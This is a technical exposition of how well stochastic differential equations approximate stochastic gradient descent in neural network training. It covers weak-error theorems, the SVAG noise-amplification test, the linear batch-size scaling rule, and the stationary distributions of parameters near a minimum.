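Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, proved that the approximation holds uniformly in time at order 2. They need strong convexity only for the average loss, though every single loss must slope upward far from the origin. They also switch off the SDE's noise outside a large ball, so that its paths stay bounded, as SGD's do. An earlier result, from Feng, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient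 Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation*, requires every batch's loss to be strongly convex near the minimum. It approximates SGD using the first two terms of an expansion of $u$ in powers of $\eta$, rather than the SDE itself. These terms depend only on the losses near the minimum.

Avoiding the full SDE was reasonable because it can reach regions that SGD never visits. In the two-example problem, each SGD step moves a run part of the way toward $-1$ or $1$, so a run that starts between them stays there. The SDE has Gaussian tails, so its solution eventually leaves that interval. If the loss had a second minimum at $x=3$, the SDE would eventually reach it, while SGD never would. A result that holds for all times can't cover such a loss unless it changes the SDE or the loss outside the region SGD visits.

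Without convexity, the derivatives of $u$ can grow like $e^{\alpha t}$ for some rate $\alpha$, and the error grows like $\eta^2e^{\alpha T}$. Li and Wang find that the approximation then holds up to a time proportional to $\log(1/\eta)$. A run of 100,000 steps at $\eta=0.1$ lasts until $T = 10{,}000$, while $\log(1/\eta)$ is only 2.3. The approximation is guaranteed for about as long as SGD takes to leave a saddle point, so the guarantee ends just as the noise starts to determine where the run goes.

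A network's loss may not be convex near a minimum either. In the network $\hat y = w_1w_2x$, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, so each minimum lies on a curve of minima along which the curvature is zero.

### Does the theorem justify the noise term?

A proof that the diffusion is a weak approximation of order 1 does not show that its noise matches that of SGD. Order 1 allows an error in each step of up to a constant times $\eta^2$, and the noise changes the second moment of a step by $\eta^2\Sigma$, which is within that limit. The approximation would still be of order 1 with any other smooth noise of moderate size, or with no noise, so gradient flow is also a weak approximation of order 1.

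Li, Malladi and Arora conclude that SGD and full-batch gradient descent should perform alike whenever the learning rate is small enough for the theorem to be informative, because gradient descent, SGD and the SDE all approach gradient flow at the same rate. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, SGD reached 89.4% test accuracy and gradient descent 75.5% at the same learning rate. They trace the sudden drop in gradient descent's accuracy to an interaction between normalization layers and weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. The gap still means that the learning rate was too large for the theorem to be informative.

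The order-2 theorem does justify the noise. The variance of the parameters around the gradient-flow path is itself of size $\eta$, so an error of size $\eta$ can be as large as the quantity being predicted. An error of size $\eta^2$ is a small fraction of it. Li and colleagues give the leading term explicitly. The covariance of the cloud is $\eta S_t$, where $S_t$ starts at zero and obeys

$$\frac{dS_t}{dt} = -S_tH_t - H_tS_t + \Sigma_t,$$

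with the Hessian $H_t$ and the noise covariance $\Sigma_t$ evaluated along the gradient-flow path. Noise feeds the cloud and curvature squeezes it. On a bumpy two-parameter loss at $\eta = 10^{-4}$, this formula agreed well with the mean and covariance of 1,000 SGD runs.

Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, asked which order-1 approximation has the smallest error. They computed the part of the error proportional to $\eta$ for gradient flow, for the standard SDE, and for an SDE whose noise covariance stays fixed at its value at the minimum. For linear regression with one weight, Gaussian inputs of variance 1, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a start at distance $\delta$ from the best weight, the coefficients of $\eta$ in the error of the average loss are:

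| Approximation | SGD's loss minus the approximation's, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| Standard SDE | $-\tfrac12 Te^{-2T}\delta^2$ |
| SDE with fixed noise | $\left(\tfrac1B-\tfrac12\right)Te^{-2T}\delta^2$ |
| Gradient flow | $\left(\tfrac1B-\tfrac12\right)Te^{-2T}\delta^2 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{4B}\left(1-e^{-2T}\right)$ |

The term with $-\tfrac12$ comes from finite steps, which approach the minimum slightly faster than continuous motion does. The terms with $1/B$ come from noise that the approximation leaves out, which raises SGD's loss. These two contributions have opposite signs, so leaving out noise can make an approximation more accurate by accident. With $T=0.5$ and $\delta=\sigma=1$, gradient flow is the most accurate of the three approximations for batches of three or more. Starting at $\delta=0.1$ instead raises that threshold to 88, because SGD then spends nearly all its time fluctuating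 around the minimum. As $T$ grows, the errors of both SDEs vanish at this order, while gradient flow keeps an error of $\sigma^2/4B$. Ankirchner and Perko checked the ranking with at least $10^8$ simulated runs per setting, but they warn that it doesn't carry over easily to losses that aren't quadratic.

### The square root of a vanishing covariance

The Fokker–Planck equation contains the noise covariance $\Sigma$, but the SDE contains its square root $\Sigma^{1/2}$, which may not be smooth where the noise vanishes. Suppose two examples have losses $\tfrac12(1+a)y^2$ and $\tfrac12(1-a)y^2$, so that $y=0$ fits both perfectly. The gradient noise is $\pm ay$, and its variance $a^2y^2$ is smooth, but the square root $a|y|$ has a kink at zero. Networks large enough to fit all their training data also have minima where the noise vanishes.

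The SDE still has a unique solution despite the kink, because the root is Lipschitz, but the expansion of $u$ needs more derivatives than the kink allows. Li, Tai and E smooth the root over a small width $\epsilon$ and then let $\epsilon$ go to zero, which requires bounds on the derivatives that don't depend on $\epsilon$. The second derivative of a smoothed $|y|$ at zero grows like $1/\epsilon$, so their argument doesn't cover this case. Ankirchner and Perko assume that the root is smooth.

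Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, remove the problem by never taking the root. For a dataset of $N$ examples, their *stochastic modified flow* amounts to giving each example its own Brownian motion $W^i$:

$$dX = -\nabla\Big(L + \frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2\Big)dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{N}}\,\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\nabla\ell_i - \nabla L\big)\,dW^i.$$

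The coefficients are now as smooth as the individual losses. The covariance is still $\eta\Sigma$, so the density of a single run obeys the same Fokker–Planck equation. Gess and colleagues prove that the approximation has order 2, with conditions only on the individual losses.

Their flow also correctly describes how two runs move when they use the same batches, which the usual SDE does not. Suppose the runs start at $y=1$ and $y=-1$. SGD multiplies both by the same factor at every step, so they remain mirror images. The usual SDE has noise $a|y|\,dW$, so the same Brownian kick pushes both runs in the same direction, one away from zero and the other toward it. Finding out whether runs from different starting points converge under the same batches requires the flow, because the Fokker–Planck equation for one run doesn't describe how two runs move together.

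Gess and colleagues extend the result to wide networks with one hidden layer. Their version of the mean-field equation keeps a noise term of size $\sqrt\eta$, which all the neurons share because they are trained on the same batches. The equation's weak error is of order $\eta^2$ once the network is wide enough.

Barbieri and colleagues study the Fokker–Planck equation when the noise vanishes in most directions. They note that a solution still exists whenever $\Sigma$ and $\nabla L$ are continuous. They prove that if the curvature is at least $\lambda$ in a ball around a minimum, nearly all the probability that starts in the ball stays in one that shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t/2}$. This holds up to a time that grows only logarithmically as $\eta/B$ shrinks, and the constant involved depends on the number of parameters. The result carries over to SGD only for as long as weak approximation holds.

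### Many parameters at once

In all these theorems, the number of parameters stays fixed while the learning rate goes to zero. Courtney Paquette, Elliot Paquette and colleagues (2022) instead let the number of parameters and the amount of data grow together. They proved that, for least-squares regression, the loss under SGD follows the loss under a diffusion, at learning rates that remain a fixed fraction of the largest stable one.

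A simple case shows how this can happen. Let the inputs have $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, let the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, and use batches of one. Write $D$ for the average squared distance to the best parameters. One step of SGD changes it to

$$D_{k+1} = \big(1 - 2\eta + \eta^2(d+2)\big)D_k + \eta^2 d\,\sigma^2.$$

The noise terms carry a factor $d$, because a small random error in each of $d$ directions adds up to a large one. Now set $\eta = \gamma/d$ with $\gamma$ fixed and let time $s$ advance by 1 every $d$ steps. For large $d$,

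$$\frac{dD}{ds} = -2\gamma D + \gamma^2(D+\sigma^2).$$

The diffusion gives the same equation up to terms of size $1/d$, for any $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$ and $d=1000$, SGD settles at $D = 1.002\,\sigma^2$ and the diffusion at $1.001\,\sigma^2$, while under gradient flow $D$ goes to zero. The noise term is as large as the drift here, so a theory can't neglect it.

The curvature in every direction is 1, so each step covers only a small fraction $\gamma/d$ of the way to the minimum. The learning rate $\eta$ is still large relative to the sum of the curvatures, which is $d$, because $\eta d = \gamma$ and $D$ diverges unless $\gamma$ stays below 2. The match depends on the errors being spread evenly over many directions, so this result does not cover a network with a few directions of very high curvature.

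### A process that switches between data subsets

The diffusion behaves as if SGD used infinitely many batches in any interval of time, however short. Latz (2020), in *Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Continuous Time*, wanted a continuous process that uses only finitely many. He observed that the learning rate in SGD sets both the length of a step and the time for which training follows one batch before drawing another. He lets the step length go to zero but does not change the time between batches. The parameters then follow the gradient flow of the loss on one subset of the data, and switch at random times to that of another.

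The path is continuous, with corners at the switches, and has no Brownian motion in it. If $p_i(\theta,t)$ is the density of runs that are following subset $i$ at time $t$, the Fokker–Planck equation gives way to $N$ coupled equations with only first derivatives in $\theta$:

$$\partial_t p_i = \nabla\!\cdot(p_i\nabla L_i) + \lambda\sum_{j}(p_j - p_i),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on subset $i$ and $\lambda$ is the rate of switching to any particular other subset. The process exists and is unique if each $L_i$ has a locally Lipschitz gradient, a condition that the network $\hat y=w_1w_2x$ meets. Latz proved that it approaches gradient flow on the average loss as the learning rate goes to zero. With a learning rate that falls slowly enough, and each subset's loss strongly convex, it converges to the global minimum.

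In the two-example problem, the process switches between moving toward $+1$ and moving toward $-1$, so like SGD it never leaves the interval between them. When the average time between switches is $\eta$, its long-run variance is $\eta/(1+\eta)$, which is close to SGD's $\eta/(1-\eta)$ when $\eta$ is small. With many subsets, the random waiting times add variance. An exponentially distributed time with mean $\eta$ has a mean square of $2\eta^2$, so the noise has twice the variance it has in SGD unless the average wait is $\eta/2$.

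At $\eta = 0.5$ in the two-example problem, Latz's process has a long-run variance of 0.33, which is further from SGD's 1 than the diffusion's 0.5 is. His process keeps the finite number of batches but not the jumps, which matter more at this learning rate.

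## Does simulating the diffusion reproduce the training of real networks?

The theorems give no usable error bound at the learning rates people actually train with, so the practical way to check the diffusion is to simulate it and compare the result with SGD. The textbook method, *Euler–Maruyama*, cuts time into slices of length $\Delta t$ and holds the drift and the noise level constant within each slice:

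$$X_{n+1} = X_n - \Delta t\,\nabla L(X_n) + \sqrt{\eta\,\Delta t}\;\Sigma(X_n)^{1/2}z_n, \qquad z_n \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

Each time slice of length $\Delta t$ in the simulation requires the gradient over the full dataset and a random vector with covariance $\Sigma$. Summing the examples' gradient errors with independent Gaussian weights gives such a vector without storing $\Sigma$, but the sum still takes a pass over all the data. With 50,000 images and batches of 125, one slice takes as much computation as 400 SGD steps. The slices must also be much shorter than $\eta$, since a simulation with $\Delta t = \eta$ is just SGD with Gaussian noise. With sixteen slices per SGD step, the simulation would take 6,400 times as much computation as the training run it is meant to check.

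### Amplifying the noise with two batches

Li, Malladi and Arora found a cheaper method in 2021, which they called *stochastic variance amplified gradient* (SVAG). It draws two independent batches at each step, with gradients $g_k$ and $g_k'$, and takes a step $l$ times smaller than SGD's along a weighted combination of them:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta}{l}\left[\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,g_k + \frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,g_k'\right].$$

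The two weights add up to 1, so the mean of the weighted sum is still $\nabla L$. Their squares add up to $l$, so its covariance is $l\Sigma$. With $l=5$, for example, the weights are 2 and $-1$, and the covariance is $4\Sigma + \Sigma = 5\Sigma$. One step of SVAG therefore has mean $-\tfrac{\eta}{l}\nabla L$ and covariance $\tfrac{\eta^2}{l^2}\cdot l\Sigma = \tfrac{\eta^2}{l}\Sigma$. Over $l$ steps these add up to the mean and covariance of one SGD step, as long as the parameters move little during those steps. With $l=1$ the weights are 1 and 0, so SVAG is the same as SGD.

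As $l$ grows, the path gets closer to continuous motion and many small random steps replace each large one, so the noise accumulated over any time interval becomes Gaussian. A run with $l=16$ needs 32 times as many batch gradients as SGD, which is feasible for a small network.

Shrinking the learning rate and batch size together, so that $\eta/B$ stays the same, would also preserve the SDE, but it would not make the noise Gaussian. If both shrink by a factor $l$, the third moment of each update shrinks only by $l$, and there are $l$ times as many updates, so the accumulated skewness stays the same. In SVAG, the third moment of each update shrinks by about $l^2$, so the accumulated skewness vanishes as $l$ grows.

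Li, Malladi and Arora prove that SVAG converges to the standard SDE. For a fixed learning rate $\eta$, a fixed training time $T$ and any smooth test function $g$ of at most polynomial growth, there is a constant $C$ such that

$$\max_{k\le lT/\eta}\big|\,\mathbb E\,g(\theta_k) - \mathbb E\,g(X_{k\eta/l})\,\big| \le \frac{C}{l}.$$

Like the proof for SGD, this one swaps one step at a time. It needs a smooth average loss, batch gradients that are Lipschitz with a constant that may vary from batch to batch, and a smooth square root of the covariance. In the theorem of Li, Tai and E, the noise disappears along with the learning rate. Here $\eta$ stays fixed, and the limit is the SDE with its noise intact. This result doesn't establish how close SGD itself is to that limit. That can be tested by increasing $l$ until the results stop changing and comparing them with the results at $l=1$.

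The two-example problem, with losses $(x-1)^2-1$ and $(x+1)^2-1$, shows how this works. The long-run variance under SVAG is $\eta/(1-\eta/l)$. At $\eta=0.5$ this gives:

| Method | Long-run variance of $x$ |
|---|---|
| SGD ($l=1$) | 1 |
| SVAG, $l=2$ | 0.667 |
| SVAG, $l=4$ | 0.571 |
| SVAG, $l=16$ | 0.516 |
| SDE | 0.5 |

The variance moves steadily away from SGD's value and toward the SDE's, so the test correctly detects that the diffusion is a poor model here.

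### Where the accuracy curves match

Li, Malladi and Arora ran the test on image classifiers. They trained the 32-layer network PreResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes over the data (*epochs*). At ordinary batch sizes, the accuracy curves for SVAG soon stopped changing as $l$ increased, and the limiting curve closely followed SGD's. The same happened at a batch size of 128 with a wider version of the network, with another architecture (VGG-16), whether or not it had normalization layers, and with learning rates that rose and fell during training. Their theorem assumes independent batches, but the accuracy barely depended on whether they drew each batch independently or shuffled the dataset once per epoch.

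When they trained PreResNet-32 with batches of 1,024 and a correspondingly larger learning rate, SVAG still converged, but to a different curve from SGD's. In such cases SGD performs worse while the SDE still performs well. They also found a mismatch at a batch size of 128 in networks with group normalization trained on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. There too, accuracy improved as $l$ increased.

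These 2021 experiments used small image classifiers, and later papers have mostly used SVAG as a tool. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* extends SVAG to Adam, the optimizer behind most language models. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) uses SVAG to study *momentum*, which replaces each batch gradient with a running average of recent ones. The experiment trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512 and the learning rate that worked best with momentum, then amplified the noise with SVAG. SGD with and without momentum behaved alike once gradient noise replaced curvature as the main source of instability. Momentum therefore helps mostly where the diffusion describes SGD poorly.

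### Replacing batch noise with Gaussian noise

An SGD run can differ from the SDE because its steps are finite or because its noise isn't Gaussian. SVAG removes both differences at once. To test the effect of non-Gaussian noise alone, Li, Malladi and Arora kept SGD's step size and replaced its noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance at every step. They trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 125 and a learning rate of 0.8, which they later cut to 0.08.

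| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 89.4% |
| Gradient descent with Gaussian noise of matching covariance | 89.3% |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 75.5% |

The shape of the noise made almost no difference to accuracy. With batches of 500 and a learning rate of 3.2, SGD reached 82.3% and training with Gaussian noise reached 82.5%. Each comparison took about a week on one graphics card, because every step with Gaussian noise uses the whole dataset. The networks couldn't use *batch normalization*, which rescales signals using averages over the current batch, because it makes each example's gradient depend on the others in its batch. The covariance of the Gaussian noise then can't exactly match that of SGD's noise.

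Two kinds of noise that give equal accuracy may still lead to different regions of the loss surface. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance does not reproduce the sharpness that SGD settles at with batches of 16.

### The linear scaling rule

The most useful prediction of the diffusion is the *linear scaling rule* for training on many machines at once. The rule is to multiply the learning rate by $\kappa$ whenever one multiplies the batch size by $\kappa$, and to keep the number of epochs the same. Eight machines that each handle a batch of 128 can together compute one step with a batch of 1,024 in about the time one machine needs for 128, and an epoch then takes an eighth as many steps. Alex Krizhevsky (2014) and Priya Goyal and colleagues (2017) found by experiment that training still works if the learning rate grows with the batch.

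The rule follows from the SDE, which depends on the learning rate and batch size only through $\eta/B$. The rule keeps this ratio fixed, so both runs have the same SDE and the same end time $T$. If SGD closely follows the SDE in both runs, their parameters must have nearly the same distribution.

Some researchers once thought that the learning rate should grow only as $\sqrt\kappa$, which keeps the covariance of a single update, $\eta^2\Sigma_1/B$, the same. But larger batches leave fewer updates, so the run would stop at time $T/\sqrt\kappa$ and reduce the loss less. The square root is the right choice for Adam, whose updates depend differently on the noise. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that learning rates for AdamW, a variant of Adam, transfer across batch sizes with the square-root rule but fail to transfer when left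 unadjusted.

When the linear rule fails, as it does at very large batch sizes, at least one of the two runs must have deviated from the SDE.

### The balance of the weight norm

Li, Malladi and Arora worked out when this must happen in networks with normalization layers. These layers rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size, so multiplying the weights that feed into them by a positive number doesn't change the output. If this is true of all the weights, the loss is constant along any ray from the origin ($L(c\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $c>0$), and every batch gradient is perpendicular to $\theta$.

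With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the update is $\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\theta_k - \eta g_k$. The two parts are at right angles, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$|\theta_{k+1}|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2|\theta_k|^2 + \eta^2|g_k|^2.$$

The average of $|g_k|^2$ is $|\nabla L|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$, where the *trace* $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance of the noise over all parameters. Let $R$, $G$ and $N$ be the long-run averages of $|\theta|^2$, $|\nabla L|^2$ and $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$, assuming that training settles into an equilibrium. The weight norm then stays constant on average, so

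$$(2-\eta\lambda)\,\lambda R = \eta\,(G+N).$$

Let $R'$, $G'$ and $N'$ be the same averages under the SDE. Its drift is also perpendicular to the weights, but continuous motion at right angles to the weights follows a circle around the origin and doesn't change their length. Only noise pushes the weights outward:

$$2\lambda R' = \eta N'.$$

SGD has the extra term $\eta G$ because a straight step of finite length leaves the circle and ends slightly farther out.

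Call the two equilibria $C$-close if $R$, $G$ and $N$ are each within a factor $C$ of their counterparts $R'$, $G'$ and $N'$. If they are, then

$$\eta(G+N) \le 2\lambda R \le 2\lambda C R' = C\eta N' \le C^2\eta N,$$

and therefore $G \le (C^2-1)N$. Closeness within a factor $C$ is impossible if the *noise-to-signal ratio* $N/G$ is below $1/(C^2-1)$.

For $C^2=2$ the threshold is 1, so if the squared gradient exceeds the total noise variance, at least one of the three averages must differ between SGD and the SDE by a factor of more than 1.41. All three averages can match within 10 percent only if $N$ is at least 4.8 times $G$. A ratio above the threshold doesn't prove that the distributions are close, since the argument covers only these three averages.

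The same balance may explain why full-batch gradient descent did poorly in the accuracy test. It has no noise, and once the network fits its training data the gradient nearly vanishes too, so almost nothing stops weight decay from shrinking the weights. Halving the weights of such a network quadruples the curvature. Li, Malladi and Arora suggest that the weights shrank until the curvature passed the stability limit of $2/\eta$ and accuracy collapsed. Some of SGD's lead may therefore come from this collapse rather than from a general advantage of noise in finding good solutions.

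The more accurate second-order SDE fixes the norm balance. Its extra drift moves the weights toward smaller gradients. In these networks the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, so the drift pushes the weights outward and adds exactly the missing $\eta G$. This term helps describe SGD, but it is probably not what makes SGD generalize well, because the plain SDE trained better than SGD where the two disagreed in these experiments.

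### Predicting the largest usable batch

Comparing two SGD runs in the same way gives a limit on the linear scaling rule. Starting from a baseline run with batch size $B$ and ratio $N/G$, the rule can't keep the two equilibria within a factor $C$ of each other if

$$\kappa > C^2\left(1 + \frac{N}{G}\right).$$

If a run with batches of 100 has a noise-to-signal ratio of 9 and $C^2=2$, the rule must fail beyond $\kappa = 20$, a batch size of 2,000. Finding this limit takes only one run with small batches, because $G$ and $N$ are easy to estimate from batch gradients once the loss has levelled off.

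Li, Malladi and Arora checked the prediction on several networks and datasets, and counted the linear rule as failing when the final test error was more than 20 percent above the lowest they had achieved. With $C^2=2$ the predicted limit was close to where the rule failed, so the condition was nearly sufficient as well as necessary. For PreResNet-32 it predicted failure at a batch size of 1,024, where the SVAG and SGD curves separated. The choice of $C^2=2$ is empirical, because no theory connects a factor of 1.41 in the weight norm with a 20 percent rise in test error. The derivation also assumes an equilibrium, so it doesn't cover early training or runs that stop before the weight norm settles. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) still cites the condition as a testable necessary condition for the SDE and for using the SDE to justify the linear rule.

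The linear rule can also work when the SDE is wrong. Suppose the gradient of each example is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, whatever the parameter $\theta$ is. The sum over a batch of $B$ examples is then a Poisson count with mean $B$. With learning rate $B\eta$, a step on the batch's mean gradient subtracts $\eta$ times this count. After $T$ examples, a run that started at zero is at $-\eta$ times a Poisson count with mean $T$, for every batch size, so the rule holds exactly. The SDE predicts a Gaussian with mean $-\eta T$ and variance $\eta^2T$. At $T=4$ it gives a 2.3 percent chance that the parameter is above zero, which can't happen in SGD because the counts are never negative. So the linear rule working for a network doesn't show that its parameters follow the diffusion.

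### Accuracy curves and distributions

Li, Malladi and Arora point out that their experiments compare only training and test accuracy and don't confirm weak convergence, which concerns every smooth test function. Very different distributions can have the same average accuracy. In the two-example problem at $\eta=0.5$, SGD ends at $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, while the SDE has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. A classifier that is right only when $x$ is positive would have an average accuracy of 50 percent under both. Two processes with different average accuracy can't have the same distribution, so the mismatch at a batch size of 1,024 is stronger evidence against the diffusion than the matches are in its favour.

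Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, also object that SVAG never computes the SDE's drift and diffusion, so it is only a second discrete algorithm that shares an SDE with SGD. In the extreme case, an optimizer compared with itself would pass the test. This is a fair criticism of small $l$. For large $l$, though, the convergence theorem guarantees that SVAG behaves like the SDE, and the test can fail, as it did at a batch size of 1,024. It is still uncertain whether $l$ was large enough, because the constant in the theorem is unknown and the only sign of convergence is that the accuracy curves stop changing.

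Compagnoni and colleagues also reviewed how other papers had tested their SDEs. They list 21 with no direct test, eight that used artificial losses or easy regression problems, and only two that integrated the equation for a neural network, both times a plain fully connected one. They then used Euler–Maruyama to integrate their own SDEs for SignSGD, which moves each parameter by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient, and for relatives of Adam. The loss under the SignSGD equation tracked the optimizer's loss on four small problems, including a transformer trained on handwritten digits and a residual network on CIFAR-10. Direct integration is therefore feasible at small scale, but these tests used optimizers other than SGD and again compared loss curves.

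The direct tests for SGD either use a simple problem or show only qualitative agreement. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares the SDE's expected final loss with the exact value and with simulated SGD, and finds the three almost identical, but on a quadratic loss, where each direction evolves separately. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) integrates an SDE for neural networks in time steps of $\eta/10$ and finds that it qualitatively matches SGD on training loss, test loss and two measures of how simple the learned features are. The SDE's noise strength is proportional to the current loss, with a constant chosen for each setting to match the SGD run. This partly builds in the agreement on training loss, so the other three quantities are a better test.

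Corlouer and colleagues simulated the SDE for *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear in between, and measured how widely the strength of the first learned feature varied at the end of training. The variance fell as they made the time slices finer, which brought it closer to their theoretical prediction. They call this weak evidence that discretization caused the mismatch in their earlier experiments. In the two-example problem, the variance $\eta/(1-\eta/l)$ likewise falls toward the SDE's value as $l$ grows. SGD takes the coarsest steps, so its parameters can spread more widely than the diffusion predicts even when the average loss looks right.

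## Does the parameter distribution settle, and into what shape?

A density is stationary when the Fokker–Planck equation gives it a rate of change of zero. To see when this happens, we write the equation as $\partial_t p = -\nabla\!\cdot J$, where

$$J = -\,p\,\nabla L - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla\!\cdot(\Sigma\, p)$$

is the *probability current*, the net flow of runs past each point. A density stays the same if as many runs enter each region as leave it. This is true if there is no net flow anywhere, and also if the runs flow in closed loops.

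### Equal noise in every direction

Suppose the noise has the same variance $s^2/B$ in every direction and at every point. Setting $J=0$ gives $\nabla p = -\frac{2B}{\eta s^2}\,p\,\nabla L$, and therefore

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\eta s^2}{2B}.$$

Physicists call this a *Gibbs density* and use it to describe matter at temperature $T$. With $s^2=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $B=50$, the temperature is 0.001. The density at a point whose loss is 0.005 above the minimum is then less than one percent of the density at the minimum.

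Musso (2020), in *Stochastic gradient descent with random learning rate*, extended the formula to SGD with momentum. If each step keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one, the temperature is $\eta s^2/2B(1-\beta)$, so the common choice $\beta=0.9$ makes it ten times higher than without momentum. Musso trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values gave practically equivalent training when the temperature was the same. This supports the scaling with $\eta/B$, but the diffusion has that scaling at all times, so the result is little evidence that training reaches the Gibbs density. Musso warned against assuming that it does.

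If $T=1/N$ for a dataset of $N$ examples and the loss is a negative log probability, the Gibbs density is the *Bayesian posterior* (the probability of each parameter setting given the data) under a flat prior. Mandt and colleagues found that, when the noise variance differs across directions, the best single learning rate for sampling from this posterior is $2BD/(N\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_1)$ for $D$ parameters. This rate gives $T=1/N$ when $s^2$ is the average noise variance per direction.

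Real gradient noise is far from equal in all directions. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) measured the noise covariance in three small image classifiers and found that its rank was between 0.3 and 2 percent of the number of parameters.

### Unequal noise near a minimum

Near a minimum with Hessian $H$, the loss is roughly $\tfrac12\theta^\top H\theta$, with $\theta$ measured from the minimum. If $\Sigma$ is constant there, the stationary density is Gaussian, and its covariance $V$ solves the *Lyapunov equation*

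$$HV + VH = \eta\,\Sigma.$$

This is the earlier equation for the parameter covariance, with the rate of change set to zero. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with curvature $h_i$, the variance is $\eta\Sigma_{ii}/(2h_i)$.

The straight-line example, whose valley has curvatures of 2.39 and 0.28, shows the effect of unequal noise. For small $\eta/B$, the Lyapunov equation gives the following variances around the best-fitting line. The last column gives the variances if the same total noise were split equally between the two directions.

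| Direction | Noise variance at $B=1$ | Parameter variance, divided by $\eta/B$ | The same with equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1.08 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Gentle | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.04 |

The parameters spread slightly further along the steep direction than along the gentle one, because nearly all the noise is in the steep direction. The Gibbs density wrongly predicts a much wider spread along the gentle direction.

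Taking the trace of the Lyapunov equation also gives the average excess loss, $\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(HV) = \tfrac{\eta}{4}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$. It depends on the learning rate and the total noise, but not on the curvatures. In the example it is $0.29\,\eta/B$ for both kinds of noise.

Mandt and colleagues tested the Lyapunov equation by fitting a linear regression to wine-quality data with SGD, and the covariance of the iterates closely matched the prediction. But *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites an earlier finding that the assumptions behind the Gaussian solution often fail for two deep image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, trained on CIFAR-100.

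### Why the noise resembles the curvature

In the table, the noise is strongest where the loss is steepest. There is a general reason for this. Suppose a model assigns a probability $q(y\,|\,x)$ to each possible label $y$ of an input $x$, and the loss is $\ell = -\log q$. The probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so their second derivatives sum to zero:

$$0 = \sum_y \nabla^2 q = \sum_y q\,\big(\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top - \nabla^2\ell\big).$$

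If the labels occur with the model's probabilities, the average of $\nabla\ell\nabla\ell^\top$ equals the average of $\nabla^2\ell$, which is the Hessian $H$. This is the *Fisher identity*. At a minimum the mean gradient is zero, so the average of $\nabla\ell\nabla\ell^\top$ is also the noise covariance $\Sigma_1$ of a single example's gradient. Dividing by the batch size $B$ gives $\Sigma = H/B$.

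The Lyapunov equation then has the solution $V = \frac{\eta}{2B}I$. Steeper directions have more noise but also a proportionally stronger pull back to the minimum, so the variance is the same in every curved direction.

The identity between gradient noise and curvature fails when the labels don't match the model's probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99 percent on every training example. With respect to the network's output before it is converted to a probability, the curvature of the loss is $0.99\times0.01 = 0.0099$ and the squared gradient is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, so the noise is 99 times weaker than the identity implies. The average squared gradient would equal the curvature if one label in a hundred were wrong, which is the error rate the model's probabilities imply. In a network that fits all its training data, the noise can still be roughly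 proportional to the curvature, but the ratio of noise to curvature shrinks along with the loss.

For squared-error losses, the noise is also proportional to the curvature if the size of the error is unrelated to the input. In the straight-line example the mean squared error is 0.5, so $\Sigma_1$ should be about half the Hessian. Three of the four entries in $\Sigma_1$ are exactly half the Hessian's, but the fourth, the variance of the slope's gradient, is 0.67 instead of 0.83. If all four had matched, the parameter variance would have been $0.25\,\eta/B$ in both directions.

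Kühn and Rosenow reviewed measurements on real networks. One group found that the two matrices matched closely in a convolutional image classifier and reasonably well in a transformer. Another found them roughly proportional but not equal, and noted that, in theory, even small gaps between predictions and labels can break the identity. The prediction of equal variance also has support. Ignashin and colleagues found equal variance along the 20 steepest directions of a small language model, and Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2021) confirmed the prediction in an image classifier.

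### When runs circulate

With the Gaussian solution, the average velocity of the runs at $\theta$ is

$$\frac{J}{p} = \tfrac12\big(VHV^{-1} - H\big)\,\theta.$$

The stationary probability current is zero only if the parameter covariance $V$ and the Hessian $H$ have the same eigenvectors, which requires the gradient noise covariance $\Sigma$ and $H$ to have the same eigenvectors. Otherwise the density stays constant while individual runs circulate around the minimum.

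In the straight-line example, the noise is slightly misaligned with the curvature, which creates a current that carries runs around the minimum once every 36 units of training time, or about 360 steps at $\eta=0.1$. However, a run's position along the gentle direction stays correlated with its earlier position for only about 3.6 units, or about a tenth of a circuit, so a plot of a single run would look like random wandering.

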